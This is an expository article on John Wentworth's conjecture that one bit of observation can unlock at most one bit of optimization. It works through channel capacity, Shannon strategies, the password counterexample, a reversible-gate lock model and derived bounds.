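# Wentworth's question: how many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?

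## What did Wentworth ask, and what is a bit of optimization?

Optimization here means steering an environment towards some outcomes and away from others. Several writers have tried to measure it in bits, information theory's unit of information. A system that can observe its environment before acting will usually steer better than one that can't. For example, a heater with a thermometer can hold a room at 20 degrees through a cold night, while the same heater on a timer mostly can't. In April 2023, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked on the discussion forum LessWrong how much observation can improve optimization. He conjectured that a system that observes n more bits about its environment can perform at most n more bits of optimization on it, and he wanted a proof or a disproof.

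He also gave the conjecture a precise form, using the theory of noisy communication channels. He conjectured that if the sender of a message, but not its receiver, observes n bits about the noise, the sender can use them to raise the bit-rate by at most n bits per use of the channel. This form is false. A counterexample appeared in the thread, and in a follow-up post on 29 April, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) wrote that one bit can unlock "arbitrarily many". The conjecture was still reasonable, and how much its failure matters depends on what one means by a bit of optimization.

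### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a variable, written H, is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0 because, as Nautilus' *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* explains, it takes no information to tell someone the result of two flips they could already predict. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

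Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing another. It equals the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains once you know Y. Suppose Alice flips a fair coin where Bob can't see it and calls out the result. If she always tells the truth, her call gives Bob 1 bit about the coin. If she calls out heads or tails at random without looking, it gives him 0 bits. If she gets it wrong one time in ten, he is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her call gives him about 0.53 bits.

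Suppose Alice now places the coin instead of flipping it, and Bob misreads it one time in ten. If she always places it heads up, Bob learns nothing from looking. If she places it heads up half the time, each look gives him 0.53 bits, the most he can get from any mix of heads and tails. This maximum is the channel capacity, the largest mutual information between what the sender sends and what the receiver gets, over all ways of choosing what to send. Capacity therefore depends only on the channel, while mutual information also depends on how the sender chooses what to send. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also point out that mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, whereas capacity presupposes complete control over the input and so has a direction, from cause to effect. This makes capacity a candidate for measuring control.

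### Two ways to count optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an older way to count bits of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure starts from a preference ordering over outcomes. It divides the number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved by the number of possible outcomes. The optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, gives the example of a system that gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the system scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. When outcomes are not equally likely by default, one replaces the fraction with the probability of doing at least as well under a default distribution, meaning one's beliefs about what would happen if the system did nothing. The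 number of bits then measures how surprising an outcome at least this good would be without the optimizer. If that probability is one in a million, the score is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

In Wentworth's definition, someone draws a goal at random and gives it to the system, the system acts, and an onlooker who sees only the outcome tries to infer the goal. The number of bits of optimization is the most the onlooker can learn about the goal, on average, which is the capacity of the channel from goal to outcome. This count needs neither a preference ordering nor a default distribution.

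Wentworth's count, unlike Yudkowsky's, requires that the system could have steered to a different result. A machine that always produces the same one-in-a-million result, ranked at the top of the preference ordering, gets about 20 bits on Yudkowsky's count. It gets 0 on Wentworth's, because the result is the same whichever goal the machine receives, so nobody can learn anything about the goal from it. If the machine had a dial with a million settings, each producing a different one-in-a-million result, both counts would give about 20 bits.

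Yudkowsky was aware of cases like the fixed machine. His example is a coin that always comes up heads. He saw no need to describe the coin as wanting to come up heads when we can just say that it always does. He thought we should treat something as an optimizer only when there is no better description that avoids the idea. But that condition only limits when to apply the number, which is still 20 bits.

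A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a different problem, using two buttons. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco. By Yudkowsky's count, whoever presses the first button exerts vastly more optimization power, although both buttons are equally easy to press. By Wentworth's count, the pair of buttons is worth exactly 1 bit, because there are two distinguishable results to choose between. Whether that is an improvement seems debatable, since Wentworth's count ignores how much is at stake, and a choice between two flavours of taco would also be worth 1 bit.

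A commenter on Wentworth's question also found capacity between goals and outcomes a counterintuitive measure of optimization power, and asked for something to read about it. Wentworth replied that he knew of no good write-up and that someone should write one. In the post, he had said he was confident in this way of making the question precise, but he supported it with an intuitive story about goals and outcomes and did not argue against the alternatives.

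The closest published concept is "empowerment", which Klyubin and colleagues define as the capacity of the channel from an agent's sequence of actions to what its sensor registers afterwards. (Hadi's March 2026 write-up of a research discussion, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, still uses this definition and credits it to them.) In their basic version, the agent chooses its actions without regard to the state of its surroundings. They noted that knowing something about that state could raise empowerment, but left the general treatment aside. Wentworth asked how large that increase can be.

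### Goal, action, observable, outcome

Wentworth's formal version has four variables, and each has one reading in terms of steering and another in terms of communication.

| Variable | For a system that steers | For a sender on a noisy channel |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, G | the target it receives | the message |
| Action, A | what it does | what the sender puts into the channel |
| Observable, O | what it may observe | the noise |
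| Outcome, Y | what results | what comes out at the other end |

The goal and the observable are independent of each other. The action depends on the goal and the observable, and the outcome depends on the action and the observable; in both cases some extra randomness may come in. As a formula,

P(G, A, O, Y) = P(G) P(O) P(A|G,O) P(Y|A,O).

Wentworth takes G to be an arbitrarily long string of independent fair bits, so that there are always enough goals, and lets the other three variables be finite. The environment fixes P(O) and P(Y|A,O). The system chooses only P(A|G,O), the way it turns goals and observations into actions, and the aim is to maximize I(G;Y). The maximum for a blind system, which must act without the observable, is its blind capacity. The maximum for a sighted system, whose action may depend on the observable, is its sighted capacity. The conjecture is about how far the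 sighted capacity can exceed the blind capacity.

Only the sender sees O, so the receiver has to work from Y alone. It is easy to use the more familiar conditional mutual information I(G;Y|O) by mistake, which Wentworth warns against. That quantity would apply if the receiver also knew the noise. Restricting the receiver to Y is natural for a system that steers, because what matters is the state the world ends up in, and nobody is there afterwards to correct that state for the noise.

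His toy example has one bit each for the action, the observable and the outcome. The observable is a fair coin, and the environment combines it with the action by exclusive or (xor):

Y = A xor O,

so that Y is 0 when A and O are equal and 1 when they differ.

Whether the blind system plays 0 or 1, the outcome is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, because the coin decides. Its actions can't shift the distribution of outcomes, so the blind capacity is 0. The sighted system can play A = O, which makes the outcome 0, or the opposite of O, which makes it 1. If it uses the first bit of the goal to choose between these, the outcome always equals that bit, so the sighted capacity is at least 1 bit. It can't be more, because a one-bit outcome can't carry more than one bit. Here one bit of observation adds one bit of optimization, which the conjecture allows.

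(The same example shows why the receiver's ignorance matters. If the receiver knew O, it could undo the xor and read off A, and then even a blind sender would get a full bit through. The sender's observation would be worth nothing.)

### From actions to policies

The goal G helps explain what the capacity means, but it makes the capacity harder to calculate. Wentworth shows how to eliminate G. In the blind case, the argument is the standard three-step one from information theory.

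- If the system uses randomness of its own in choosing an action, let it read spare bits of G instead. G is as long as one likes, so there are always spare bits. The outcome is related to the rest of G just as before, and may now reveal something about the spare bits as well, so I(G;Y) can't fall. One may therefore assume that the action is a deterministic function of the goal.
- The goal affects the outcome only through the action. Given that the action is a function of the goal, it follows that I(G;Y) = I(A;Y).
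- By reading enough fair bits the system can produce any distribution over actions it wants, to whatever precision. (To play some action three times in eight, say, it reads three bits and assigns three of the eight combinations to that action.)

So the blind capacity is the maximum of I(A;Y) over all distributions P(A). This is the textbook capacity formula, with the noise O treated as part of the channel.

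For a sighted system, the first step still holds but the second fails, because the action no longer carries all the information that passes from goal to outcome. In the xor example, a sighted system that wants the outcome to equal the first bit of its goal plays that bit xor O. It steers the outcome through the combination of its action and the observation. Its actions alone look like fair coin flips, unrelated to the goal or the outcome. I(A;Y) is therefore 0, even though I(G;Y) is 1.

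Wentworth's remedy is to treat that whole pattern as the thing the system chooses. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each value of the observable. The goal determines the policy and affects the outcome only through it. The same argument as for actions then gives a sighted capacity of max I(policy;Y), where the maximum runs over all distributions of policies that are independent of O. The xor example has two actions and two values of the observable, so there are only four policies and one can list them all.

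| Policy | Action if O = 0 | Action if O = 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, evenly |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, evenly |
| Copy O | 0 | 1 | always 0 |
| Invert O | 1 | 0 | always 1 |

A blind system can only choose between "always 0" and "always 1", whose outcomes are indistinguishable. A sighted system can choose with equal probability between "copy O" and "invert O", whose outcomes never coincide, so it gets 1 bit. A sighted system can also ignore what it sees and follow any blind policy, so its capacity is never smaller than the blind system's.

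With G gone, the conjecture fits on a line:

max I(policy;Y) − max I(A;Y) ≤ H(O).

The conjecture is that sighted capacity minus blind capacity is at most H(O), the entropy of the observable O. If O consists of n independent fair bits, then H(O) = n, which gives the informal conjecture. If O is more predictable, H(O) is smaller and the conjecture is stricter.

### Shannon's strategies

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had worked out how to calculate the left-hand maximum in that formula 65 years earlier. In *Channels with Side Information at the Transmitter* (1958), he considered a channel whose behaviour depends on a state that the transmitter learns and the receiver doesn't. As Keshet, Steinberg and Merhav explain in *Channel Coding in the Presence of Side Information*, he replaced this channel with an ordinary one that has the same outputs and a much larger set of inputs.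 Each input to the new channel is a function from states to inputs of the old one. Information theorists call these functions strategies, or Shannon strategies, and they are the same as Wentworth's policies. The capacity is max I(T;Y), where T is the strategy. In the lecture slides *The Role of Side Information in Communication and Data Compression*, the same result appears as max I(X(·);Y), where the dot stands for the state that the transmitter will see. This matches Wentworth's formula except for the choice of letters.

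With |A| actions and |O| values of the observable, there are |A|^|O| strategies, so two actions and a ten-bit observable already give 2^1024. But Keshet and colleagues add that reaching capacity never requires more strategies than there are outcomes. In the xor example, two of the four strategies are enough, and these are in the bottom rows of the table.

Wentworth maximizes mutual information for a single round, with one goal, one observation, one action and one outcome. Shannon also considered many uses of the channel, with a fresh and independent state each time, and proved that the same maximum is the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which the sender can transmit messages with as few errors as one likes. This rate is achievable because any code written in strategies becomes a code for the real channel when the sender applies each strategy to the current state. The sender can't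 exceed it by keeping a record of earlier states. The message and the record together only pick a strategy for the current state, and the record contains no information about that state, so each use of the channel still yields at most the capacity. So if a steering system's environment starts afresh every round, remembering old observations doesn't raise the number of bits per round.

All this assumes that the sender learns each state only as it comes up. In 1980, S. I. Gel'fand and M. S. Pinsker found a different capacity formula for a sender who knows the whole sequence in advance. The standard example is a computer memory with some cells stuck at 0 or 1, where the writer has mapped the bad cells before storing anything. Shannon's formula applies to Wentworth's system because the system sees O and then acts, once. According to Kim (2008), in *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels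 with Feedback*, Shannon saw feedback as the main use of his result. A sender who hears back from the receiver is a special case of a sender with extra information.

Shannon's theorem doesn't settle the conjecture, however. It gives the sighted capacity of any channel, and the ordinary formula gives the blind capacity. Wentworth asked about the difference between them, and being able to calculate both capacities doesn't by itself limit how large that difference can be.

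## Why is the conjecture false, and is the counterexample fair?

Yair Halberstadt, a commenter on the thread, made the first attempts to disprove the conjecture. He imagined a channel that removes either every 11 or every 00 from the string it receives. A sender who doesn't know which pair will be removed needs a roundabout encoding that works in either case. With one bit of observation, the sender would know which pair to avoid and could use a much simpler encoding, which seemed to save many bits.

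Wentworth found this plausible but didn't see how to prove it. A proof would have to show that no blind encoding does nearly as well, and blind encodings can be clever. For example, they can produce different outputs in the two cases, as long as the receiver can tell enough of the inputs apart.

Halberstadt then offered a simpler version, in which the channel removes either all the 0s or all the 1s. A blind sender can convey the number n by sending n 1s followed by n 0s, so that n symbols arrive in either case. A sighted sender needs only n symbols, half as many.

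Alex Mennen, who had helped Wentworth formulate the question, pointed out that this saving is worth nothing. The capacity is finite only if there is some maximum length, say N symbols. A blind sender can then convey n by sending n 1s and N − n 0s. If 1s arrive, the receiver counts them, and if 0s arrive, the receiver subtracts their number from N. A sighted sender can't do better, because the receiver still sees only a row of identical symbols, between 0 and N of them. (There is a small wrinkle. If nothing arrives, the receiver can't tell whether the sender sent all 0s or all 1s, so the blind sender should avoid one of these. With N = 7, that leaves 7 messages against the sighted sender's 8, a difference of at most 0.2 bits. The conjecture allows 1.)

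Halberstadt had counted the symbols that the sender saves. Capacity depends on how many messages the receiver can tell apart in one use of the channel, not on their length. He accepted the point. Even his wasteful encoding loses only 1 bit by this measure, since it halves the largest number one can send.

### One bit that doubles the capacity

Wentworth tried to repair the example. Let the action A be an n-bit number and the observable O a fair coin flip with value 0 or 1. Then Y = A if A is even and O = 0, or if A is odd and O = 1. Otherwise Y = 0.

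A sighted sender sets the last bit of A to match O and chooses the other n − 1 bits freely, so the sighted capacity is about n − 1 bits. A blind sender's number gets through half the time, delivering n bits. When it doesn't, the receiver learns nothing, because odd and even numbers are equally likely to fail. The blind capacity is therefore about n/2 bits.

With n = 101, the observation raises the capacity from about 50 bits to 100. The conjecture fails even with n = 5, where one observed bit raises the capacity from about 2.5 bits to 4, a gain of 1.5 bits. Wentworth was now "basically convinced" that the conjecture was false and began to guess how large the gain could be.

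### The password example

He then posted a more dramatic version as the answer to his own question, and credited Halberstadt's attempts as stepping stones. In this version a password guards a channel that can carry very long messages. The observable O is the password, a string of random bits. The action A consists of a message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the outcome Y is the message, and if it is wrong, Y is 0. (The parity example is much the same thing with a one-bit password, where the last bit of A is the guess.)

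Suppose the password has 50 bits and the message has 1,000,000.

- A blind sender guesses right with probability 2^−50, or about once in 1.1 quadrillion tries. A wrong guess tells the receiver nothing about the message, because it is equally likely whatever the message is. The blind capacity is therefore 2^−50 × 1,000,000 bits, or about a billionth of a bit.
- A sighted sender always enters the right password, so the whole message gets through every time. The sighted capacity is about 1,000,000 bits.

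The conjecture allowed a gain of 50 bits, and the actual gain is about a million bits. If the blind sender tried once a second, with a new password each time, the first message would take on average about 36 million years to get through.

The gain has no upper limit, because the message can get longer while the password stays the same. The last bit of the password can also be worth far more than the others. A sender who knows 49 of the 50 bits guesses the remaining one correctly half the time, which gives a capacity of about 500,000 bits. Learning the last bit adds another 500,000.

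Wentworth also proposed a stronger "bonus" conjecture, that the gain is at most I(A;O), the information that the sighted sender's actions carry about the observable. I(A;O) can't exceed H(O), which is 50 bits here, so the password example refutes this conjecture too.

### Is a lock a fair example?

dr s objected in the thread that the example felt like a cheat. The "real" question was how much leverage one can get from knowing something about the world and thinking intelligently about it. Here the leverage comes from an artificial arrangement. A lock exists precisely so that a short key gives access to everything behind it, but the world as a whole doesn't seem to work that way. If it did, we would have magic, with tiny formulas or gestures producing massive results. Perhaps the conjecture still held for closed physical systems, where thermodynamics limits what anyone can achieve by observing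 and acting.

This objection doesn't rescue the conjecture as Wentworth stated it. He made a claim about all environments, so one exception refutes it, and environments with locks do exist because people build them. It also doesn't matter that someone had to build this lock, because the blind sender faces the same one and the gain measures only what the observation adds. But the objection could motivate a different conjecture, about environments that nobody has set up in advance.

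Another commenter doubted that such a conjecture would hold either, since a few bits of knowledge often make a big difference even without a lock. Maxwell's equations are short, and knowing them lets you do electronics. If you know which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, you can produce huge amounts of food and explosives.

dr s replied that this is knowledge of the laws of the world, whereas O is knowledge of its state. Someone who runs the Haber process needs both. They must know that a particular tank contains the right ingredients at a certain purity, and the amount of this knowledge grows roughly in proportion to the output. The laws are regular, so one can write them down briefly and use them over and over. I think this answers the two examples.

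In Wentworth's formula, the laws are the term P(Y|A,O). The blind and the sighted system both have this term from the start, so neither example shows what an observation can add.

The same reply tried to account for the laws as well, by counting all the experiments from which people had inferred them. Even that record is smaller than the sum of the applications. It is larger only if each application counts as another experiment confirming the law, but then it is larger by definition, which makes the limit a weak one.

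Wentworth suggested instead a bound in the style of Landauer, on the mutual information between the policy and the whole world, including the agent. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that losing information in a computation implies an increase in entropy, according to the talk *Exploring Fundamental Dissipation Limits of Reversible Computing Technologies from Non-equilibrium Quantum Thermodynamics*. Under Wentworth's bound, a password could give someone a great deal of control over one part of the world, but not over the world as a whole.

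Wentworth feared that such a bound would be trivial. If the world includes the agent, it also includes the agent's policy, so knowing the whole world means knowing the policy. The mutual information between the world and the policy is then just the entropy of the policy, whatever the agent observes or does. He didn't see how to get around this.

### A lock in a reversible world

The password example destroys information, because the message disappears after a wrong guess. The laws of physics are reversible at the microscopic level, so they shouldn't destroy information. In the follow-up post, dr s therefore asked whether a lock could exist in a reversible world, hoping to disprove Wentworth's answer.

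The world in this model is a tape of N bits, some known and some random. A fixed rule turns each state of the tape into the next, and one can always run the rule backwards. The tape has several regions:

- an action region, whose bits the system can set as it likes at the start;
- an observation region, which the system can read but not change;
- a target region, where the system tries to write bits that carry as much information as possible about its goal;
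- two fuel regions, one full of 0s and the other full of 1s.

The rule is a series of simple operations called gates. A Fredkin gate takes three bits and swaps the second and third if the first is 1. Doing this twice restores the original state, so the gate is reversible.

The simplest lock compares two bits, b₁ and b₂, and swaps two others, b₃ and b₄, if the first two are equal. One can think of b₁ as the guess, b₂ as the password, b₃ as the message and b₄ as the target. The lock has to swap b₃ and b₄ because copying the message would erase whatever the target held before. It also needs two fuel bits, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, and three gates:

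1. If b₁ is 1, swap f₁ and f₂.
2. If b₂ is 1, swap f₁ and f₂.
3. If f₂ is 1, swap b₃ and b₄.

These gates act as a lock, even though the world is reversible. If the guess matches the password, the first two gates swap the fuel bits either twice or not at all, so f₂ is still 1 and the third gate moves the message to the target. If the guess is wrong, they swap the fuel bits exactly once, so f₂ becomes 0 and the message stays where it was.

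The lock uses up its fuel in the sense that the two fuel bits now depend on whether the guess was right. On their own, these bits look random, so later calculations can't rely on them. dr s compares this to combustion, which is reversible in principle but doesn't look reversible. A system that knew the password can work out that both fuel bits are back where they started, so only a system that had to guess loses them. The need for fuel also depends on which gates are available. A four-bit gate that swaps two bits whenever two others are equal would do the whole job in one step, without fuel.

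To use the lock, the system needs a description of it. Specifying one position on a tape of N bits takes L = ⌈log₂ N⌉ bits, so a Fredkin gate takes 3L bits and the lock takes 9L. On a tape of four million bits, L is 22, so controlling a single bit requires a 198-bit description of the lock.

One can describe the four-bit gates for a long message as a loop, because they all compare the same two bits and then swap the next pair in line. The loop takes 4L bits for the addresses and another 20 for the length of the message, so a million-bit message on the same tape needs 108 bits. Without the loop, each bit of the message needs its own gate description of 4L bits, for a total of 88 million bits. The laws of nature are similarly regular, and dr s thinks this is why people can get so much leverage from so little information.

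These figures weaken the complaint about cheating. Even if we count the laws as well as the one-bit password, the system needs only about 109 bits of knowledge to control a million bits.

The system may not know all the laws, however. Suppose it cares about n of the N bits on the tape and doesn't know what a fraction u of the gates do. For this calculation the post uses Toffoli gates, which change only one bit at a time. Each unknown gate then has a chance of n/N of changing a bit that the system cares about. If t is the number of gates that have run,

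dn/dt = −un/N, so that n(t) = n(0) e^(−ut/N).

Control therefore decays exponentially. On a tape of four million bits with a tenth of the gates unknown, the system loses half its bits after about 28 million gates. In a program of a million gates, it would lose only about 2.5%, so ignorance of the laws hurts long plans much more than short ones. Even a system that knew all the laws would lose some bits if it didn't know the full state of the tape, because gates keep mixing known bits with unknown ones.

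According to dr s, there is no limit to how much optimization one can get out of a single bit, even in a reversible world. The only constraints are practical, such as the need for fuel and for knowledge of the laws. This conclusion carries some weight because dr s had set out to show the opposite.

The model lets the system set its action bits without using up any resource, which dr s acknowledged was "a bit of a sleight of hand". A complete world would also have to contain the system's mind and memory on the tape. An earlier sketch in the thread required two bits of fuel for every action bit the system sets, so a million-bit message would use two million bits of fuel. But the supply of fuel would then limit optimization, and the password would still be only one bit long.

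Whether locks would ever arise by themselves is still an open question. dr s suggested that randomly chosen laws probably wouldn't contain a lock, but didn't prove this or define what would make a set of laws "natural".

### Who deserves the credit?

A commenter on the follow-up post argued that most of the optimization happens when someone builds the mechanism. Suppose a button either opens several doors at once or closes them all. Both results may be very specific, but the builder already narrowed the future down to these two. Whoever presses the button only chooses between them, which is 1 bit of optimization.

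This is correct for the button, and Wentworth's count gives the same answer. But as dr s pointed out, the button offers only one bit of action. The password example is more like a panel that has a separate switch for every door and works only for someone who enters the password. With a million doors, the builder makes 2^1,000,000 arrangements possible and leaves the choice among them to that person.

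Another objection was that the credit should be shared between the new observation and what the system already knew. Suppose the top player of an online game has resources worth 1,000 bits of optimization, and you learn the 40 bits that let you into the account. The objector denied that those 40 bits alone give you the 1,000, because you couldn't do much with the login details without any knowledge of the game or of what the account can do.

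dr s largely agreed. If you count the rules of the game in uncompressed form, as its source code, and add the password, you always have more bits of knowledge than of optimization. But people who steal accounts don't know the source code. They get by on a much shorter description of how the game works, and for this reason dr s doubted that the inequality was a hard theorem. A small amount of knowledge can yield a larger amount of optimization, but only if the world is already set up to allow it.

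This is a good objection to the claim that 40 bits are enough by themselves. But Wentworth asked what additional bits of observation can add for a system that already knows how its environment works. For a player who knows the game, the answer is still about 1,000 bits.

Ben Amitay made a related remark in the original thread. He hadn't thought much about the mathematics, but he considered the conjecture "at least wrong in spirit". He gave the example of a language model, which isn't very good at being an assistant by itself but needs only a fairly small amount of optimization to steer its existing capabilities towards being a good one. He thought the assistant was already there, with a very small but not negligible probability. In a sense the optimization was already there too, though he thought this sense would be hard to capture mathematically.

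This was an opinion from 2023, and he gave no measurements. It also differs slightly from the conjecture, because the small input is training that people apply to the model, not an observation the model makes. It resembles the password example in that a blind sender's message also has a small chance of getting through, and the password only makes it certain.

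## How much can an observation add at most?

After the password example, Wentworth asked how much one bit of observation can add at most. M. Y. Zuo, another commenter, suggested that there was no limit. There is no absolute limit, because the message behind the password can be any length. But Wentworth was looking for a limit that depends on the blind capacity. For example, if one bit could at most double the blind capacity, a system that could do little without the bit couldn't do much with it. Zuo saw no reason to expect this kind of limit either, whether at 2, 10 or 100 times the blind capacity.

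Wentworth guessed that one observed bit could at most roughly double the capacity, as in the parity example, plus a small extra term. He included the extra term because one bit raises the capacity from 0 to 1 in the xor example. Halberstadt called tripling "definitely a hard max", as long as the blind sender can reliably send a bit. He reasoned that a blind sender could send one message for each value of the unseen bit, and a third to say which is which. He then tightened the limit to doubling plus whatever it takes to send a single bit. Neither gave a proof.

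### A bound from the definitions

Wentworth offered two intuitive arguments for a limit. The first was that a system that can't see O can guess its value and do whatever is best for that value. If the guess is right with probability P(o), the system achieves at least that fraction of what it could have achieved by knowing O. The second was that a system can bring about at most as many outcome distributions as it has policies, and observing one more bit doubles the logarithm of the number of policies.

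Counting policies gives a limit that depends on the number of actions and can be far above the blind capacity. The xor example has two actions, but its blind capacity is 0. The guessing argument is closer to a proof, but it doesn't account for the receiver not knowing whether the guess was right. Once we allow for this, we get a bound in three steps. Suppose O has k possible values, and let C_o be the capacity when the sender and the receiver both know that O = o.

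1. The sighted capacity is at most the average of C_o, which is Σ P(o) C_o. Showing O to the receiver as well can't reduce the capacity, and if both sides know O, they can't do better than to use the best code for each value. (Keshet and colleagues describe how to reach this average. The sender prepares a separate code for each state and switches between them as the state changes, and the receiver sees the same states and can sort the symbols again.)
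2. A blind sender can bet on a single value of O. Let o* be the value with the largest P(o) C_o, and let the sender use the actions that are best for o*. If the receiver knew O, at least P(o*) C_o* bits would get through. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(A;Y,O) = I(A;Y) + I(A;O|Y). The receiver's ignorance of O therefore costs I(A;O|Y), which is at most H(O), so the blind capacity is at least P(o*) C_o* − H(O).
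3. The average in step 1 has k terms, and none of them is larger than P(o*) C_o*. Therefore

sighted capacity ≤ k × (blind capacity + H(O)).

For a fair bit, k is 2 and H(O) is 1, so the sighted capacity is at most 2 bits more than twice the blind capacity. This confirms Wentworth's guess, with 2 bits as the small extra term. Halberstadt's limit of tripling also holds when the blind capacity is at least 2 bits, because the extra 2 bits are then no more than the blind capacity itself. That limit fails for very small blind capacities, as the xor example shows.

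The bound also applies to the last bit of a longer observation. One commenter imagined feeding bits one at a time into a hash function, which mixes its input so thoroughly that every bit but the last seems worthless and the last seems to reveal everything. Another replied that someone missing only the last bit can prepare an action for each of its two possible values. The reply is correct for capacity. If learning a final fair bit, independent of the others, raises the capacity to 1,000,000 bits, the capacity must already have been at least 499,999 bits.

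One can tighten the bound by replacing H(O) with the entropy of whether the sender's bet was right, since that is all the receiver needs to know in step 2. The answer is yes or no, so its entropy is at most 1 bit, and far less if the bet is very unlikely to be right. The bound for the password example is then about 1,000,051 bits, and the actual sighted capacity is about 1,000,000.

If the blind capacity is exactly 0, a simpler limit of log₂ k applies. Every action then gives outcome y the same probability, q(y). A policy chooses one action for each of the k values of O, and each choice contributes at most q(y) to the probability of y. No policy can therefore raise the probability of y above k·q(y), so the outcome reveals at most log₂ k bits about the policy. The xor example reaches this limit.

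When the k values are equally likely, log₂ k equals H(O), so the conjecture is true for a system whose blind capacity is 0, meaning that it can do nothing without observing. Oddly, a 50-bit password can add at most 50 bits to such a system, but it can add a million bits to one whose blind capacity is a billionth of a bit.

### A lock that works 1% of the time

The factor by which an observation O can multiply the capacity depends on how many values O has. Entropy can be a poor guide to this number, so the factor can be well above 2^H(O), although the two match for a fair bit, which can double the capacity.

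Suppose the lock in the password example works 1% of the time. The sender learns from the observable whether the lock is working and, if it is, the 50-bit password. The observable's entropy is about 0.08 bits for whether the lock works, plus 1% of 50 bits for the password, or 0.58 bits in total.

A sighted sender gets a million bits through 1% of the time, so its capacity is about 10,000 bits. A blind sender must also guess the password, which divides the capacity by 2^50, leaving about nine trillionths of a bit. The observation therefore multiplies the capacity by 1.1 quadrillion, whereas 2^0.58 is 1.5.

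This is consistent with the bound because O has 2^50 + 1 possible values. Its entropy is low because entropy is an average. In 99 cases out of 100 the sender learns only that the lock isn't working, which is very little information, and in the remaining case it learns about 57 bits. If the lock worked even more rarely, the entropy would be lower but the factor would stay at 2^50. So Zuo was right in the sense that no formula using only the blind capacity and the entropy of O can bound the sighted capacity.

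### Noise that the sender can cancel

The conjecture does hold for channels that add the noise to the signal. Suppose the signal A, the noise O and the outcome Y are whole numbers from 0 to m − 1, and Y = A + O, wrapping around to 0 after m − 1. The blind capacity is log₂ m − H(O). A sighted sender can't exceed log₂ m, because there are only m outcomes, so the gain is at most H(O). A sender who sees the noise gains exactly this much by subtracting it in advance. The xor example is the case m = 2.

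(The xor example also refutes Wentworth's bonus conjecture, because the sighted sender's actions carry no information about O and yet the gain is 1 bit.)

Sometimes the sender has only a clue about the noise. Erez and Zamir (2000) found the capacity for this case in *Noise prediction for channels with side information at the transmitter*. The sender predicts the noise from the clue and subtracts the prediction, choosing its predictions to minimize the entropy of the remaining noise. The capacity is log₂ m minus this minimum entropy.

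For example, suppose a dial with eight positions turns 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps too far, with equal probability. The noise has 2 bits of entropy, so the blind capacity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If the sender knows in advance whether the error will be at least 2 steps, it can aim 2 steps short when it will be. The remaining error is 0 or 1 steps, which is 1 bit of entropy, so the capacity rises to 2 bits. One bit of observation has added one bit of capacity, and it can't add more with this kind of noise, because subtracting a prediction of the error can't remove more uncertainty than the observation resolves.

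Much real noise is continuous, so describing it exactly would take infinitely many bits. Lapidoth and Marti (2020), in *Encoder-Assisted Communications over Additive Noise Channels*, therefore studied a helper who observes the noise and describes it to the sender at a limited rate of R_h bits per channel use. They proved that this help raises the capacity by exactly R_h when the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and the sender's average power is limited.

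In a technique called flash help, the helper describes a tiny part of the noise very precisely and ignores the rest. Suppose the helper can send 1 bit per use of the channel, over 1,000 uses. It devotes all 1,000 bits to just 10 of the uses, 100 bits each. The sender subtracts the noise in those 10 uses almost perfectly and can fit roughly 100 extra bits into each, which adds about 1,000 bits in total, or 1 per use averaged over all 1,000. The other 990 uses carry messages at the ordinary capacity. The smaller the part the helper describes, the closer the overall rate gets to the ordinary capacity plus the helper's rate, R_h.

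*On Error Exponents of Encoder–Assisted Communication Systems* (Merhav, 2020) examines a version in which the helper sees all the noise in advance. This is realistic if the "noise" is the signal of a nearby transmitter that has its signal ready before sending it. Wentworth's system sees O only when it has to act, but according to Lapidoth and Marti, flash help also works when the helper observes the noise as it occurs. Merhav showed that the help is essentially equivalent to a second, noiseless line from the sender to the receiver, with a capacity of R_h.

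This limit applies only when the helper doesn't know the message. *Message-Cognizant Assistance and Feedback for the Gaussian Channel* (2023) gives a strictly higher capacity when the helper knows the message and assists both the sender and the receiver. The difference is largest when the signal is weak compared with the noise. Wentworth excludes such cases by making the observable independent of the goal, but a real system can often choose what to observe based on its goal.

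Lapidoth and Wang's *State-Dependent DMC with a Causal Helper* (2023) gives an example with two hidden coins. The sender transmits two bits. The first arrives intact and determines which coin is XORed with the second. Without help, the capacity is 1 bit. If the helper can send one bit and knows the message, it reports the value of the coin that will be used, and the sender gets both bits through. If the helper doesn't know the message, the capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Knowing the message lets the helper choose which coin to look at, which raises the gain from about 0.58 bits to 1.

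### Why a lock is different

A sender who sees O can compensate for the receiver's ignorance of it. By the chain rule, this adds at most H(O) bits of optimization. But the sender can also choose actions that suit the value of O, and H(O) does not limit how much this adds.

With added noise, adapting the action to O helps only because the receiver doesn't know the noise. If the receiver knew the noise, it could subtract it, and the sender could use all m numbers equally often whatever the noise was. More generally, the conjecture holds whenever the same distribution of actions is best for every value of O. A blind sender who used this distribution would achieve the average of C_o if the receiver knew O, and not knowing O reduces this by at most H(O).

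With a lock, the action that works for one password fails for every other. A blind sender would still have to guess the password even if the receiver knew it.

Lapidoth and Wang also describe a channel that works much like a lock. The sender picks one of two hidden coins and guesses how it landed. If the guess is right, a long message gets through. Otherwise, the whole output is random. With a 100-bit message, the sender's input has 102 bits, including the choice of coin and the guess. A blind sender guesses right half the time, so the blind capacity is at most 51 bits. One bit of help per use raises it to at least 100.

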